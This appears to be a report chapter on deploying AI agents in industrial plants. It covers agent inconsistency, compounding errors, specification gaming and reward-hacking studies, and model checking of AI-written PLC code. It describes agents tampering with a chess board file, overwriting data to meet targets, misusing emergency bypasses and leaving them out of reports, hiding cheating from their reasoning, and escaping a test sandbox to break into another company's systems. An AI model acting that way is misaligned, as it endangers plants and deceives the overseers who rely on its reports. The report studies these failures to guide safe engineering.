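Repeatable software gives the same output only for the same input, and a working plant rarely supplies the same input twice. Even the wording of the instruction may vary. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to reword each of their test tasks in five ways without changing its meaning. Some agents became noticeably less successful, although the latest models generally did somewhat better. Surprisingly, most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, yet many did worse when a task was reworded. A plant can deal with this by giving the agent a standard, tested instruction.

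An agent's sensor readings cannot be standardized. If a tank's level changes from 61.2% to 61.3%, the proportional term of a PID controller changes by *K*p times 0.1, so similar readings lead to similar valve positions. Similar readings do not guarantee similar actions from a language model. It typically receives the reading as text, and when the choice between two very different actions is close, a different digit could change which one it picks. Tests on office tasks give little idea of how often this would happen in process control.

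Memory also causes variation, because many agents keep notes from earlier work. An agent that recorded a sticking valve last week may avoid that valve tonight, while a fresh copy would use it. Replies from tools also differ between runs, for instance when someone has updated a database or a query times out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the memory and replaying recorded replies when testing whether a run is reproducible. This works in a laboratory, but an agent running a plant needs live readings. Operators could still clear its memory between jobs, though it would lose anything useful stored there.

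Finally, the model may change. A supplier can update it, or run it with less numerical precision to save money, without telling customers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method for detecting such changes by comparing a service's outputs with those expected from the original model. However, a different model may have been adjusting setpoints for hours before such a check raises an alarm. A plant can rule out unannounced updates by keeping its own copy of the model, but if it rents access, it has to rely on its contract.

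### How errors build up

An agent may take hundreds of steps in a night, so a small error rate per step can lead to a large error rate per run. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

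These figures are often too pessimistic, because an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. If errors occur with probability *e* per step and the agent repairs a fraction *r* of them in time, the chance of finishing *n* steps with no lasting error is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors repaired, an agent completes 100 steps without a lasting error about 90% of the time, instead of 37% with no repairs. The plant's ordinary controls may absorb other mistakes, such as a setpoint that is slightly wrong for a minute. But *r* is likely to be lower for physical actions than for office work, because an agent can easily repeat a failed database query but cannot recover gas it has vented.

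Whether errors are independent also matters. An agent that makes no errors on 99 nights out of 100 and gets every step wrong on the remaining night still averages 99% success per step, but it completes 99% of its 100-step runs perfectly, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. The total number of errors is the same, but they all fall on one night, perhaps one with unusual cold or a faulty sensor, when the plant has the least margin for them. The agent is also less likely to repair these errors, because whatever misled it will probably mislead it again when it checks its work. One error can also cause others. If the agent writes a false reading into its memory, every later step that uses the reading may go wrong.

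### What consistency tests have found

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether models that usually answer correctly do so every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeat, those five passed an average of 86% of families, ranging from about 81% to 92%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they lacked consistency more than ability.

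If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right (such as four tries at each of four variants) only about 61% of the time. The actual average was 86%, which suggests that the mistakes are concentrated in certain families. An operator who found these weak spots could plan around them.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because it was built from prompts that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that reads gauges from camera images than for one that receives numbers. The exam consists of single questions, without tools or long sequences of actions.

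Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with tools. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, at temperature zero where they could set it. One set of 165 tasks involved web browsing and file handling, and another set of 26 involved airline customer service. For each task, they scored the consistency of the outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

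Consistency was low across all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. This may be harmless in customer service, but in a boiler house it is dangerous to start the burner before the water pump. Five runs per task are enough to expose frequent inconsistency, but not a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

Long tasks may make agents less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, divided models' errors into two parts:

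error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the scatter between attempts. An agent that always sets a column 2°C too hot has a bias, while one that is sometimes 5°C too hot and sometimes 5°C too cold has a large variance but no bias. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts at the same question, even though these were about as accurate on average as shorter ones.

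Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This extrapolates a long way from tests of 2025 models on exam questions and code. Variance can also make up a growing share of a model's error while its total error falls, because bias can shrink faster than variance. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that an agent that is steady over ten steps will be equally steady over a thousand.

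Averaging many attempts reduces the scatter. In the same study, averaging up to 32 answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. The researchers consider this impractical for real-world actions because nobody can reset the world between attempts. A plant could still collect several proposals for a setpoint and apply the median once. This would protect against an occasional wild proposal, but not against a mistake that most of the proposals share.

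### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this often gives operators advance notice of the next action. If the text concludes that the heating setpoint should go down to 84°C, the agent will probably issue that command, though it may do so within a second. The reasoning is a much weaker guide to what the agent will do an hour later, after it has received further tool replies. It is weaker still as a guide to another run. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the reasoning is itself generated token by token, so a second run may produce a different argument and reach a different decision.

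Current models can also solve hard problems without writing out all of the steps, so their written reasoning may omit whatever determined the action. Reading it is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a misunderstanding that the command alone would not. But an operator who has time to read the reasoning before the agent acts also has time to check the proposed command, which is what will reach the plant.

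### Steadier models and repeatable output

There is some evidence that the problem is going away as models improve. On the Google exam, the best model passed 92% of families, while a much weaker one passed 19%. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules than older ones and judged their own chances of success more accurately.

However, overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years of releases they studied, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the more open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model knows more ways to do a job. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that, in one family of models, scatter made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors on easy questions, but its share stayed the same or grew on the hardest ones. Newer models therefore seem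 steadier at any given easy task. Companies will probably use the improvement to give agents harder and longer tasks, so the agents they deploy may not become much steadier.

Engineers can make an agent's output repeatable, which is useful after an incident. If they have logged the agent's inputs, they could replay the run, find where it went wrong and confirm that a correction works. However, a repeatable agent that makes a mistake will make it again whenever the same inputs recur, so asking it a second time will not help.

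Even if an agent always responds the same way to the same input, engineers cannot infer from this how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. A unit with 50 sensors, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of readings. Most will never occur, but tests can cover only a minute fraction of those that might. Engineers can test a PID loop at a few points and use its equation to work out how it behaves between them. They have no comparable equation for an agent, so a good result at one point is weaker evidence about nearby points.

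Forecasting how often an agent will behave unsafely may be more realistic than forecasting each action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this from records of past runs. It sorts each moment into a limited set of states, such as "stove on, agent out of the kitchen", and counts how often each state leads to each other state. It uses these counts to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that falls too low. It needs no information about how the agent chooses its actions. In driving scenarios, the monitor gave up to about 16 seconds' warning of violations, with no false alarms. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before.

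The method has not yet been shown to work in a plant, where records of dangerous runs are scarce. Its counts would also become unreliable if the model or equipment changed. An expert has to define the unsafe states in advance, so the monitor could miss an agent that reached its goal in a harmful way the expert had not imagined.

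## When an agent meets its goal by unintended means

Suppose control-room operators get so many alarms that they have begun to ignore them, and an engineer tells an agent to reduce the number. One alarm sounds when the pressure in a vessel passes 6.0 bar, and an interlock stops the process at 7.0 bar. The agent could trace the alarms to a sticking valve and ask for a repair. It could also raise the alarm limit to 6.8 bar, which takes a second and silences most of the alarms. That would meet the engineer's request, but if the pressure later climbed by 0.1 bar a minute, operators would get 2 minutes' warning before the interlock acted, instead of 10.

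Specification gaming means meeting the literal goal or measure in a way its author did not intend. When the measure is the reward used in training, researchers call it reward hacking, though many now use that term for any cheating by an agent. NIST describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

Other failures can look like specification gaming. If the agent types 68 instead of 6.8, it has made a random error, which serves no goal and may not recur on the next run. If it misreads the engineer's instruction as a request for wider limits, a clearer instruction should correct it. If it switches the alarm off because an outsider planted text in a maintenance log telling it to, it is serving the outsider's goal. Specification gaming can happen without an outsider, and it tends to recur because the loophole still gives the best score the next night.

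Engineers sometimes widen an alarm limit because it was set too tight. A reviewer who sees only the new value of 6.8 bar in the command therefore cannot tell whether the agent found a badly set alarm or an easy way to lower the alarm count.

### How a gap in the goal becomes an action

The problem begins with a measure that leaves something out. For any action *a*, let *V* be its value to the engineer, *M* its score on the chosen measure and *C* the cost that the measure omits:

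*V*(*a*) = *M*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)

Here *M* is the reduction in alarms and *C* includes the lost warning time. An agent that picks the action with the highest *M* ignores *C*. This does little harm as long as *C* is small for actions with a high *M*, but *C* may be very large for the action with the highest *M*.

An agent that considers more options is more likely to find such an action. If one option in 1,000 is a loophole that outscores every legitimate option, an agent that considers 10 options at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, compared with 63% for an agent that considers 1,000. Real agents do not search at random, and they may recognize a loophole and reject it, so better search does not necessarily lead to more use of loopholes.

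Agents also meet goals by unintended means during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that developers score models on stand-ins for what they care about, such as whether code passes automated tests rather than whether it works. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Early systems found loopholes more or less by accident. A simulated boat, for example, went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race.

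Later models have used more elaborate means. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a 2025 test in which Palisade Research told several models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs by editing the file that stored the board. An agent with access to files can do this, whereas an ordinary chess program can only make chess moves.

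If the engineer forbade changes to alarm limits, the agent might instead lengthen the delay before an alarm sounds, or cut production until nothing triggers one. Adding warning time to the measure would be better, but the engineer would still have to think of everything else that matters.

### Targets that conflict with rules

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when a performance target conflicts with a rule. In each of its 40 scenarios, five of them in logistics or industry, an agent works with files and commands on an isolated computer. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model claimed without evidence that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were data-entry errors and overwrote them.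 Some scenarios include a deliberately weak check, such as one that confirms a safety log exists but doesn't examine its contents. An agent in a plant might face similar choices about a failed quality test or a missing inspection record.

The May 2026 version covers 12 models. Each model faced every scenario twice, once with an order to reach the target and once with only a statement that a lot depended on it. A panel of AI models graded the runs for severity. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. Nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25%. A model with no violations across 40 scenarios could still have a true violation rate of up to about 9% in scenarios of this kind.

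Toning down the instruction helped only partly. In 50 pairs of runs, a model broke a rule when ordered to reach the target but not under the softer wording, while in 30 pairs the reverse happened. Behaviour also varied with the agent's role. Models preparing a journal submission manipulated data in 66.7% of runs, against 4.5% when they did nearly the same statistical checks for a grant renewal. A model's good record in one job may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in the next.

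When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the 11 that had broken rules recognized at least 82% of their violations as unethical. Many violations were therefore not simple misunderstandings, though judging a finished run may be easier than noticing a violation during a long task.

### Rules the agent has already read

Plants keep many of their rules in written procedures. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such rules when doing so prevents them from finishing a task. It ran 12 open models on 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organizations, including a manufacturer. In each scenario, a user hands over a task and leaves. The agent can complete it only by breaking a rule in an internal document, and everyone who could grant an exception is away. An agent that follows the rule has to stop before finishing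 and report back.

Agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs. When the researchers told them to finish the job and sent them back to work if they stopped early, the rate rose to 43.6%. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had appeared in the agent's input before the agent first used a work tool. An AI judge examined a sample and found that in 89% of cases the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Under pressure to finish, the violation rate ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models.

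When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, agents under the same pressure broke it in only 8.5% of runs. Putting the most important rules in the instruction is therefore an easy improvement, though a plant may have far too many procedures to include them all.

The agents' most common violation in the judged sample was using an emergency option after the normal path was blocked, even though the conditions for using it did not apply. Plants have such options too. For example, staff may be able to bypass an interlock during start-up or maintenance, and an agent with access to the bypass might use it to meet a production target. The agents in the sample often left the violation out of their final reports, so a plant supervisor who read only an agent's morning summary could miss one.

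Not all cheating is this explicit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models on tests of hacking skill and found that every one sometimes tried to break the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. When asked about it later, they called it wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood what was allowed. An engineer may never learn whether an agent misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it, and the effect on the equipment is the same either way.

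Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. If several agents in a plant share a record of past work and one of them widens an alarm limit, widening limits could become their usual way of dealing with alarms.

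### What a cheating rate says about a plant

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker shows how often agents running on each of 20 models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

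The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the ranking near the top is less certain. For instance, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A plant manager would want to know how often an agent's cheating would cause harm. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

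harmful events per year = *N* × *c* × *g* × *h*

The expected number of harmful events per year is *N* × *c* × *g* × *h*, where *N* is the number of runs per year, *c* is the share of runs in which the goal conflicts with a rule, *g* is the share of those conflicts in which the agent cheats, and *h* is the share of cheats that get past the plant's protections and cause harm. Suppose an agent runs every night, its goal conflicts with a rule on 5% of nights, and 10% of cheats cause harm. If *g* is 4.1%, harm occurs about once in 13 years. If *g* is 62.8%, it occurs slightly more than once a year.

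The benchmarks measure only *g*, and only on computer tasks designed to tempt the agent. Li and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate incident rates in deployment. The rate in a plant could be lower, because safety rules there may be clearer, or higher, because the work is longer and less familiar. The benchmarks are more useful for choosing between models. If one model cheats in half its runs and another in 1%, a buyer has good reason to avoid the first. Engineers can also reduce *c* by setting goals the plant can reach, and *h* by improving the plant's protections.

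There is evidence that agents cheat outside tests too. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 217 of these reports as reward hacking and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. The reports are unverified and come mainly from software forums, where plant operators are unlikely to post. They also cannot show how often agents misbehave, because there is no count of uneventful runs.

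### Three incidents in ordinary IT

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). This is a clear case of specification gaming, since the answers would have let the agents earn the score without doing the work. It is less certain how much of the blame belongs to the models. OpenAI attributed the event to them, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) describes a debate about how far agents can act on their own. TechTarget points out that in several breaches by AI models that summer, the model exploited an unintended opening, such as a configuration error.

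*AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, summarizes a Financial Times report of a second case. According to the newspaper, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the AI coding assistant Kiro try to resolve an issue on its own in December 2025, and the agent's intervention caused a 13-hour disruption to a tool for exploring cloud costs. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role" (a wrongly set group of permissions) and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. ICAEW's account does not explain why Kiro acted as it did, so this may have been an ordinary error.

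In the third case, someone in Australia used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the case on 11 August. ASD (2026) connects the case to specification gaming, but also lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such behaviour more likely.

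All three incidents and the other cases that ICAEW collected occurred in ordinary IT. They are evidence of what agents may do with access to software, but not of how often an agent in OT would do something similar. A comparable event in a plant might also be harder for outsiders to recognize, because a company could record it as a bad setpoint or an operator's mistake.

### Are these failures of permissions?

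Amazon's reply suggests a broader objection, that incidents like these are failures of permissions, not reasoning. An agent can use a loophole only if someone has left it open. If the gym's server had refused bookings outside the allowed period, the assistant could not have made one, however it reasoned.

Experiments partly support this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

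But permissions cannot explain why models with the same access behave so differently. Li and colleagues gave all 12 models the same files and commands, and some rewrote the data much more often than others. An engineer who finds a misconfigured role may report it or leave it alone. Whether an agent does either depends largely on its training.

It is also hard to close every loophole without preventing the agent from doing part of its job. The agent that reduces alarms may need permission to correct alarm limits that are wrong, but the same permission lets it silence useful alarms. A plant could restrict how far the agent can move each limit, but it would still depend on the agent's judgement within that range.

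Closing one loophole may also lead an agent to find another. According to Rogero, OpenAI's agents misused an internal system for more than two months before a crash in early July alerted the company. OpenAI withdrew their access, fixed the flaws it had found and continued training. Within days the agents found another way to misuse the system, and the attack on Hugging Face came soon afterwards.

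The objection is more useful for preventing this behaviour than for explaining it. Withholding a permission limits an agent whichever model runs it, as long as the restriction holds, so it makes sense for engineers to start there. But how an agent behaves within its access matters more as that access becomes more useful.

### How far instructions and training help

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat, which is worth doing but is not reliable enough to serve as an interlock. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and stated that cheating would mean automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted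 from searching the web to probing the test's own systems.

Training probably makes more difference. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including training for alignment, matter substantially. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

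However, a plant that replaces its model with the next version could get one that commits more violations. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violation rates fell in five families and rose in four. Most of the changes were within the margin of error, but two increases exceeded it. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5.

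Good behaviour learned in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Rogero describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Similarly, models in Thaman's benchmark that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman's explanation is that current training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

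That would be a serious weakness in a plant. The agent told to save steam might behave well for months because it can meet its target by the intended means. If a cold night or a fouled heat exchanger then made that impossible, the agent would have an incentive to use unintended means. A trial in mild weather would not reveal this weakness.

Developers have tried more direct methods, with mixed results. If they penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it can learn to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting loopholes is allowed, so that exploiting one does not teach it to disobey instructions. This has worked better, but researchers do not fully understand why and have found gaps in it.

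Li and colleagues recommend training models on cases where they cannot meet a target without breaking a safety rule, and rewarding them for keeping the rule. Plants can apply the same idea when they write an agent's instructions. If the instructions count "I could not reach the steam target within the limits" as a completed job, the agent has less reason to look for another way to reach the target.

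## Agents that write control code

An agent that can edit control logic has far more ways to reach a target than one that can only change setpoints. An agent that moves two valves, each to one of 100 positions, has 10,000 possible commands, and an engineer could simulate the plant's response to every one. A program of 200 characters, drawn from a set of 50, could take 50²⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁴⁰. Most would not compile, but nobody could list the ones that would. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes the ability to write code as a strength of agents in digital markets, because it means they are not limited to functions that someone defined in advance. In a plant, it also means that engineers no longer have a list of actions to check.

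### Code that outlasts the agent

A PLC runs its program in repeated cycles, or scans. At 10 cycles a second, the program runs 864,000 times a day, whether or not the agent that wrote it is still connected. A setpoint also stays where the agent left it, but operators can see it on a screen. If a faulty line of code takes effect only under a condition that arises at random about once every two years, the fault has a 78% chance of staying hidden for the first six months. By then, staff may have forgotten why the line is there.

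Persistence is also an advantage, because the program is fixed once written and engineers can read, test and analyse it before it runs, even though the agent might write a different one tomorrow. Variation between an agent's runs therefore matters less when the agent writes a program for someone to check than when it sends commands to a live plant, provided the check is good enough.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

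There is a mathematical limit on such checks, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns what programs do, not what their text looks like. "Contains a timer" is a property of the text, while "never leaves the heater on at high temperature" is a property of behaviour. The theorem covers the partial computable functions, which are all the input-output behaviours that programs can have, including running forever on some inputs. It can be put as follows:

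Let *P* be a property that at least one partial computable function has and at least one lacks. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the function that program computes has *P*.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. It assumes that a program which runs forever on every input lacks *P* (if it has *P*, the proof uses the opposite property instead), and it takes some program *Q* that has *P*. For any program *M* and input *w*, a programmer can write a new program *R* that runs *M* on *w*, discards the result and then does whatever *Q* does. If *M* stops, *R* behaves exactly like *Q*, so it has *P*. If *M* never stops, *R* never reaches *Q*, so it lacks *P*. A perfect checker for *P* could therefore be used on *R* to determine whether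 *M* stops. Since no algorithm can always determine that, the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides a nontrivial behavioural property for every program, but a particular program can still be proved to have such a property. For example, a program whose only line sets the heater to "off" provably never turns it on. A checker may also return "unknown" for some programs, and the plant can reject those even though the agent is free to write them.

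Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, but a PLC's memory is finite. Most PLCs also have a watchdog, a timer that stops the controller if a cycle takes too long, so no cycle can run forever. A program with *b* bits of memory has at most 2*ᵇ* states. A checker could in principle examine every state the program can reach, so questions about its behaviour are decidable. The practical difficulty is the number of states. Ten on/off variables have 1,024 combinations, and adding one 32-bit counter multiplies that by about 4.3 billion. This growth, which engineers call state explosion, hinders the checking of PLC programs far more than Rice's theorem does.

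### A heater that ignores its alarm

Consider a tank heater with this rule in its PLC:

heater on = started AND level adequate AND NOT high temperature

The temperature sensor sometimes sends a false signal for a second or two, which switches the heater off. An engineer asks an agent to stop these nuisance trips. The agent adds a timer so that the rule ignores a high-temperature signal until it has lasted 30 seconds.

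The engineer then runs four tests, and the new program passes them all. The heater comes on when someone starts it with enough water in the tank, goes off when the level falls, no longer trips on a two-second false signal, and is off when the high-temperature signal has been on for a minute. The program passes the last test because that test checks the heater only at the end of the minute and misses the 30 seconds for which it stayed on.

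Model checking automatically searches all the states a program can reach, under any sequence of inputs, for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the violation. The new program runs at 10 cycles a second and has to count how many cycles in a row the signal has been on, up to 300. Combined with the three on/off inputs, this count gives 1,204 reachable states, which a computer can search almost instantly.

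Suppose the engineer states the property "when the high-temperature signal comes on, the next cycle switches the heater off". If *h*t means that cycle *t* reads the signal as on, and *q*t means that the heater is on at the end of that cycle, the requirement is:

for every *t*, if *h*t then not *q*t

The checker finds a counterexample two cycles long. In the first cycle, the heater is running normally. In the second, the high-temperature signal comes on and the heater stays on.

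If the engineer instead states "if the high-temperature signal stays on, the heater eventually switches off", the program passes because the heater switches off after 30 seconds. This result is correct, but the requirement sets no time limit, so a program that waited 30 hours would also pass.

Whether a 30-second delay is dangerous depends on the equipment. A 50 kW heater delivers 1.5 megajoules in that time, which would warm 200 litres of water by about 1.8°C, but 10 litres trapped in a blocked pipe by about 36°C. The program does not show which case applies. A one-second delay might be sensible for filtering out false signals, yet the strict property would reject it. Somebody who knows the plant has to decide how long a delay is acceptable and write that limit into the property.

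### Model checking at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses model checking on real control programs. In 2019, its engineers developed a tool that automatically translates PLC programs into mathematical models, because writing the models by hand takes specialist knowledge. *PLCverif* (2022), a paper named after the tool, explains that testing is not enough because even automated tests cannot cover every case, so they cannot guarantee that the logic is correct.

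*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) describes the use of model checking on a safety program for one of CERN's accelerators. Model checking found mismatches between the program and its specification before the system went into service. Some were bugs in the program, but in others the specification was incomplete or wrong, and the counterexamples helped experts correct it. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), some of the safety violations that PLCverif found at CERN had passed manual review. However, state explosion prevented the engineers from checking some of the larger functions.

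One way to limit state explosion is to check only a fixed number of cycles. At 10 cycles a second, a bounded check of the first 100 cycles covers 10 seconds of operation, which is enough to find the heater's fault but not a fault that appears only after the signal has been on for 30 seconds. An unbounded proof covers any number of cycles. *ESBMC-PLC+* points out that PLCverif's unbounded method struggles with programs with timers or counters, which are common in plants.

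### What studies of AI-written code have checked

Researchers have built several systems in which language models write Structured Text, a text-based PLC language in the IEC 61131-3 standard. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) sent errors from a compiler and a model checker back to the model so it could correct its code. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided planning, coding, debugging and validation among several agents. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made its agent pass a series of checks again after every edit. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with reference programs cycle by cycle. The studies' success rates are not comparable because each study counted something different.

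| Study | Tasks | What counted as success | How it was checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakih and colleagues | 40 files from a code library | The code compiles | Compiler | Up to 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 short programs | Stated properties hold | PLCverif | 68% on easy tasks, 42% on medium ones |
| Tu and colleagues | 117 separate programs | At least 80% of stated properties hold | PLCverif with the model checker nuXmv | Mean of 73% across seven models, best 82% |
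| Tu and colleagues | 65 sections of plant projects | Outputs match a reference program's | Running both programs | Mean score of 52 out of 100, best 65 |
| Chen and colleagues | 301 programs | Every output matches the reference after every cycle | Running both programs | 75% at the first attempt, 83% with repairs and self-tests |

Compiling is the weakest of these criteria, since the altered heater program would still compile. Across eight models and four ways of using them, Chen and colleagues found that 84% of programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When models wrote a program in one go, they succeeded on 87% of the shortest tasks but only 49% of the longest.

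The results for Liu and colleagues come from a summary in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026). These results rest on very few tasks, only seven of them of medium difficulty. *AutoPLC* (2024), which describes a rival system, reports that its developers could not reproduce the results because the implementation details had not been released.

The 80% threshold that Tu and colleagues used is also lenient for safety. Their tasks average just over five properties, so a program can often violate one and still pass. The altered heater could violate the high-temperature property and still pass if it started correctly, stopped at low water and satisfied two other properties.

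Tu and colleagues separately analysed 1,293 programs from their system. Of these, 32 contained a standard on-delay timer, and the PLCverif set-up could not decide any of the 174 properties of those programs. The altered heater uses such a timer. An engineer could replace it with a count of cycles, as in the example above, but the proof would then apply only to the rewritten program.

Fitting code into an existing project proved harder than writing a separate program. One task, from a coking refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. The agent's first version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. It found and corrected the error after running the program with a simulated low flow. The agent's mean score was 52, compared with 31 for the best rival system. However, the scoring excluded outputs whose names marked them as alarms or faults, which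 are among those a safety engineer would most want to check.

The strongest model in both 2026 studies was GPT-5.5. Newer models have since overtaken it, so current success rates are probably higher.

### When the agent writes its own checks

An agent can produce tests as easily as code. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests from the requirements, write five versions of the program in a separate session, repair those that did not compile, and pick the one that did best on the tests. Most of the improvement came from having five versions to choose from. Using the model's tests to choose, instead of taking the first version that compiled, added only 1.6 percentage points.

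The models' tests were often wrong. In a trial on 24 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues ran them on the reference programs. The tests' expected outputs were correct for 84% of cycles, but the reference program passed every test in only 75 of the 138 sets. An agent that trusted the other 63 sets might try to fix a program that already worked.

A mistake shared by the code and the tests is more dangerous. If the agent misinterprets the requirement as allowing the heater to run for 30 seconds after a high-temperature signal, it will write a test that requires the heater to be on after 10 seconds, and the faulty program will pass. Writing the tests in a separate session does not prevent this when the same model works from the same ambiguous requirement.

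Formal methods can have the same weakness. Fakih and colleagues had the language model translate the plant's requirements into a formal description, which nuXmv then used in its checks. If the language model misunderstands the requirements, the result may be a valid proof of the wrong property. PLCverif reduces this risk by translating the program itself, but somebody still has to supply the properties. If an agent is told to get its code through verification and can edit the properties, the easiest way may be to weaken them, for example by replacing "in the next cycle" with "eventually".

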